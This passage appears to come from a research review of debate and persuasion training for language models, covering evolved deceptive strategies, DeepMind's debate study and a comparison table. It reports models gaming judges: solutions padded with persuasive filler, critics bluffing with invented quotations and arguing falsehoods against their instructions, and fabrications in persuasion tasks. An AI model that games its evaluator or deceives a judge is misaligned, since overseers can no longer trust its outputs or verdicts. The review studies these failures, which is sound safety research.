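With 50 drafts and 10 draws, there is a 65 per cent chance that one of the judge's five favourites is selected, compared with 10 per cent for a single draw. Researchers can therefore increase the pressure on one debater at a time by drawing more times, without generating new drafts.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, and choosing the most effective critiques over ordinary ones made almost no further difference. On the puzzles, selecting for the judge's approval raised accuracy by 20 points even without a critic, so a weak judge doesn't always reward the wrong things. Adding a rebuttal improved results for programs and puzzles but worsened them for mathematical proofs.

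If an ordinary critic is enough, much of the case for training two debaters against each other disappears. The experiment can't settle whether one is enough, because it covered only 28 problems and the critics had no hidden reasoning to help them look for a flaw before writing. Selection among existing drafts also can't produce a trick the model never tries. A trained proposer can gradually discover such a trick and then use it on every problem, and a fixed critic will never learn to answer it.

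### Breeding debate strategies

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) applied selection to instructions for debaters. They began with 35 short instructions in seven families, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The deception family included "You invent data" and "You lie". In each generation, debaters following these instructions competed in debates about a story that the judge couldn't see. The researchers then discarded the weaker half of each family, and a language model wrote variations on the rest.

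Strategies that won more debates also tended to make the judge more accurate on new questions when both sides used them. In one set of runs the correlation was 0.89. That figure probably overstates the relationship among serious strategies, because it includes a seventh family of strategies that the researchers bred to argue badly, which would widen the range of performance at the low end.

Over 20 generations with the smallest model, rational argument led for most of the run, but deception overtook it in the last two. If the run had ended just before then, rational argument would have appeared to win. Two generations are too few to show that deception would have stayed ahead.

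The design kept deceptive instructions from dying out while they were still losing to rational ones, because selection took place only within each family. In an ordinary population, they might have disappeared before they improved. Gradient training guarantees neither that deception will survive nor that it will disappear, since a model can keep a rarely used strategy and return to it once it starts to win.

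Reedi and colleagues also bred instructions for helping the judge find the right answer. These usually did better on the training questions, but the instructions bred for winning often did as well or better on new ones. The difference was largest with very few training questions. The researchers nevertheless advise against using persuasion as the only goal, because it can reward deceptive strategies.

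### Training both debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain in judges' accuracy from training models to debate. An earlier attempt had found no significant increase. The study also used stories hidden from the judge and assigned each debater an answer, so half of the training arguments defended falsehoods.

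*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, comes closer to the original proposal because one debater, Alice, chooses her own answer. She solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and in the comparison condition a weaker model judges her solution without seeing a critique. In the debate condition Bob, the same model as Alice in a different role, first writes a short critique. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes for her, and Bob's is the remainder. Training updates Alice and Bob but not the judge, and the known answers are used only to measure the results.

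The researchers tracked how well the judge separated right solutions from wrong ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$(t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{A(1-A)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the share of right solutions the judge accepts, $f$ the share of wrong solutions it accepts, $\pi$ the share of all solutions that are right, and $A$ the share of all solutions the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives it a score of 0.49. If Alice then learns to make every solution sound convincing, so that the judge accepts 69 right and 27 wrong ones, her reward rises from 80 to 96 per cent while the judge's score falls to 0.20.

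Without Bob, Alice's reward rose while the judge's score fell steadily, and Alice's accuracy also fell after an early peak. She learned to add passages that did no mathematical work but influenced the verdict, and one type eventually appeared in almost every solution. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, although its parameters never changed.

With Bob, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer, and Alice kept her accuracy. At its peak it was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without Bob and 77.3 when the reward came from the known answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the gap:

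$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} \approx 0.45.$$

The increase in peak accuracy is small, and the paper acknowledges that its statistics overstate how certain it is. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop.

Part of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers made each update a quarter as large, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. So after the same number of steps, she had been under less pressure to exploit the judge than in the comparison condition. A run without Bob at the same slower rate would show how much this matters. Slower training probably doesn't explain the higher peak.

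Irving and colleagues had worried that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. To check, the DeepMind researchers matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear cycle. In another test, they told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction whether or not Bob took part, evidently because Alice won more often by solving the problem. This is a mild test, because a dishonest habit learned in training might be harder to remove than an instruction.

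### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob's reward depended only on the judge rejecting Alice's solution, so whenever she was right, he had to argue for a falsehood to earn it. In some runs, his instructions told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely later. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instructed its debaters never to concede, and the reward taught Bob much the same behaviour against his instructions.

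Many of his objections were sound and pointed to steps that Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that debate training teaches players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

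They found more of it when they weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffing, including invented quotations, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was given a rebuttal, the judge's verdicts held up better and her accuracy came close to what it had been with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal, even though her rebuttals became more emphatic and accusatory too. With the ordinary judge, a rebuttal had made no difference.

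The DeepMind paper also discusses a concurrent experiment with a less encouraging result, in which another group trained Qwen3-30B debaters on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the exploitation got worse over time. The DeepMind researchers suspect that the problems were too easy. If the model can already solve and criticise nearly everything at the start, it has little left to learn except persuasion. This explanation remains a guess, because the two experiments also differ in their models, training methods and limits on the critic.

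Solutions can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because training only requires right solutions to win more often than wrong ones. Suppose 60 solutions in 100 are right, and the judge accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct on 72 of the 100. After the critic learns to attack every solution, the judge accepts only 20 per cent of the right ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge is now correct on only 50, but a right solution wins four times as often as a wrong one, so training continues to favour right solutions.

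A developer who wants only good solutions might tolerate such a critic, but a developer who plans to use the critiques or rely on the verdicts could not. Correct solutions could also lose their advantage if the critic became equally persuasive against every solution.

### Knowing the flaw and convincing the judge

A critic is useful only if it can tell right solutions from wrong ones and lead the judge to the right verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* had found that untrained critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right from wrong. The DeepMind researchers trained Bob on each skill separately, using solutions from a fixed Alice and rewards based on known answers. Bob learned to classify solutions quite accurately, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent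 for Bob to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

Prover–verifier training, a related approach, deals with this by training the checker as well, so that the stronger model learns to write solutions that a weaker one can verify. Training the checker requires problems with known answers, which are missing in the very cases debate is meant for. A developer would have to hope that a checker trained on problems with known answers also works on problems without them.

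Better rules don't guarantee good training either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under the prover–estimator rules, in which one side estimates probabilities instead of searching for the flaw. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still present the work as a study of misaligned incentives.

### What separates the experiments

The table compares the main experiments. In all of them, the only penalty the sender could face for a false statement was losing the judge's approval.

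| Experiment | Who answered the sender | Judge | What could be checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Only the juror | Larger model | Evidence list, but not as part of the reward | Many more fabrications |
| El and Zou | Nobody | Separate AI model | Nothing during training | Usually more false claims |
| Wen and colleagues | Nobody | People with little time | Passage or program | Approval rose without accuracy |
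| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Only the judge | Model without the story | Marked quotations | Judge became less accurate |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Opponent | Model without the story | Marked quotations | Judge became more accurate |
| DeepMind, no critic | Nobody | Weaker model | Mathematical steps | Accuracy rose, then fell |
| DeepMind, critic | Opponent | Weaker model | Mathematical steps | Accuracy rose and lasted |

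The experiments with good results had an opponent and those with bad results didn't, but the ones with good results also gave the judge more to check. They all used quotations that software had verified or mathematics that the judge could partly work through. The DeepMind judge could solve about two thirds of the problems unaided. The experiments without opponents used sales pitches, prosecutions and questions answered in a hurry, where the judge had less to go on. Comparing one row with another therefore can't show whether an opponent would help where the judge can't check anything. Khan and colleagues and DeepMind each tested the opponent's effect within a single experiment, which is stronger evidence, but only for cases where checking is possible.

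Judge strength is unlikely to explain the pattern. The Old Bailey juror was a much larger model than the prosecutors, yet they persuaded it of almost anything. The DeepMind judge was weaker than the debaters and did better with a critic's help. Within the DeepMind experiments, though, a weaker judge was easier to exploit, so strength does matter when the rest of the setup stays the same.

The effects of penalties and opponents are also hard to compare, because the Old Bailey experiment tested penalties without an opponent and the debates had opponents without separate penalties. Researchers could compare them by adding a defence lawyer to the Old Bailey game. The lawyer would have the same evidence list and a reward for lowering the juror's probability, and could challenge any claim that wasn't on the list. Researchers could then run the same cases with the same juror, with and without the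 lawyer, and with and without a penalty for each fabrication. They would also have to count the lawyer's own fabrications, since Bob's record suggests that an opponent trained to win will start to invent objections.
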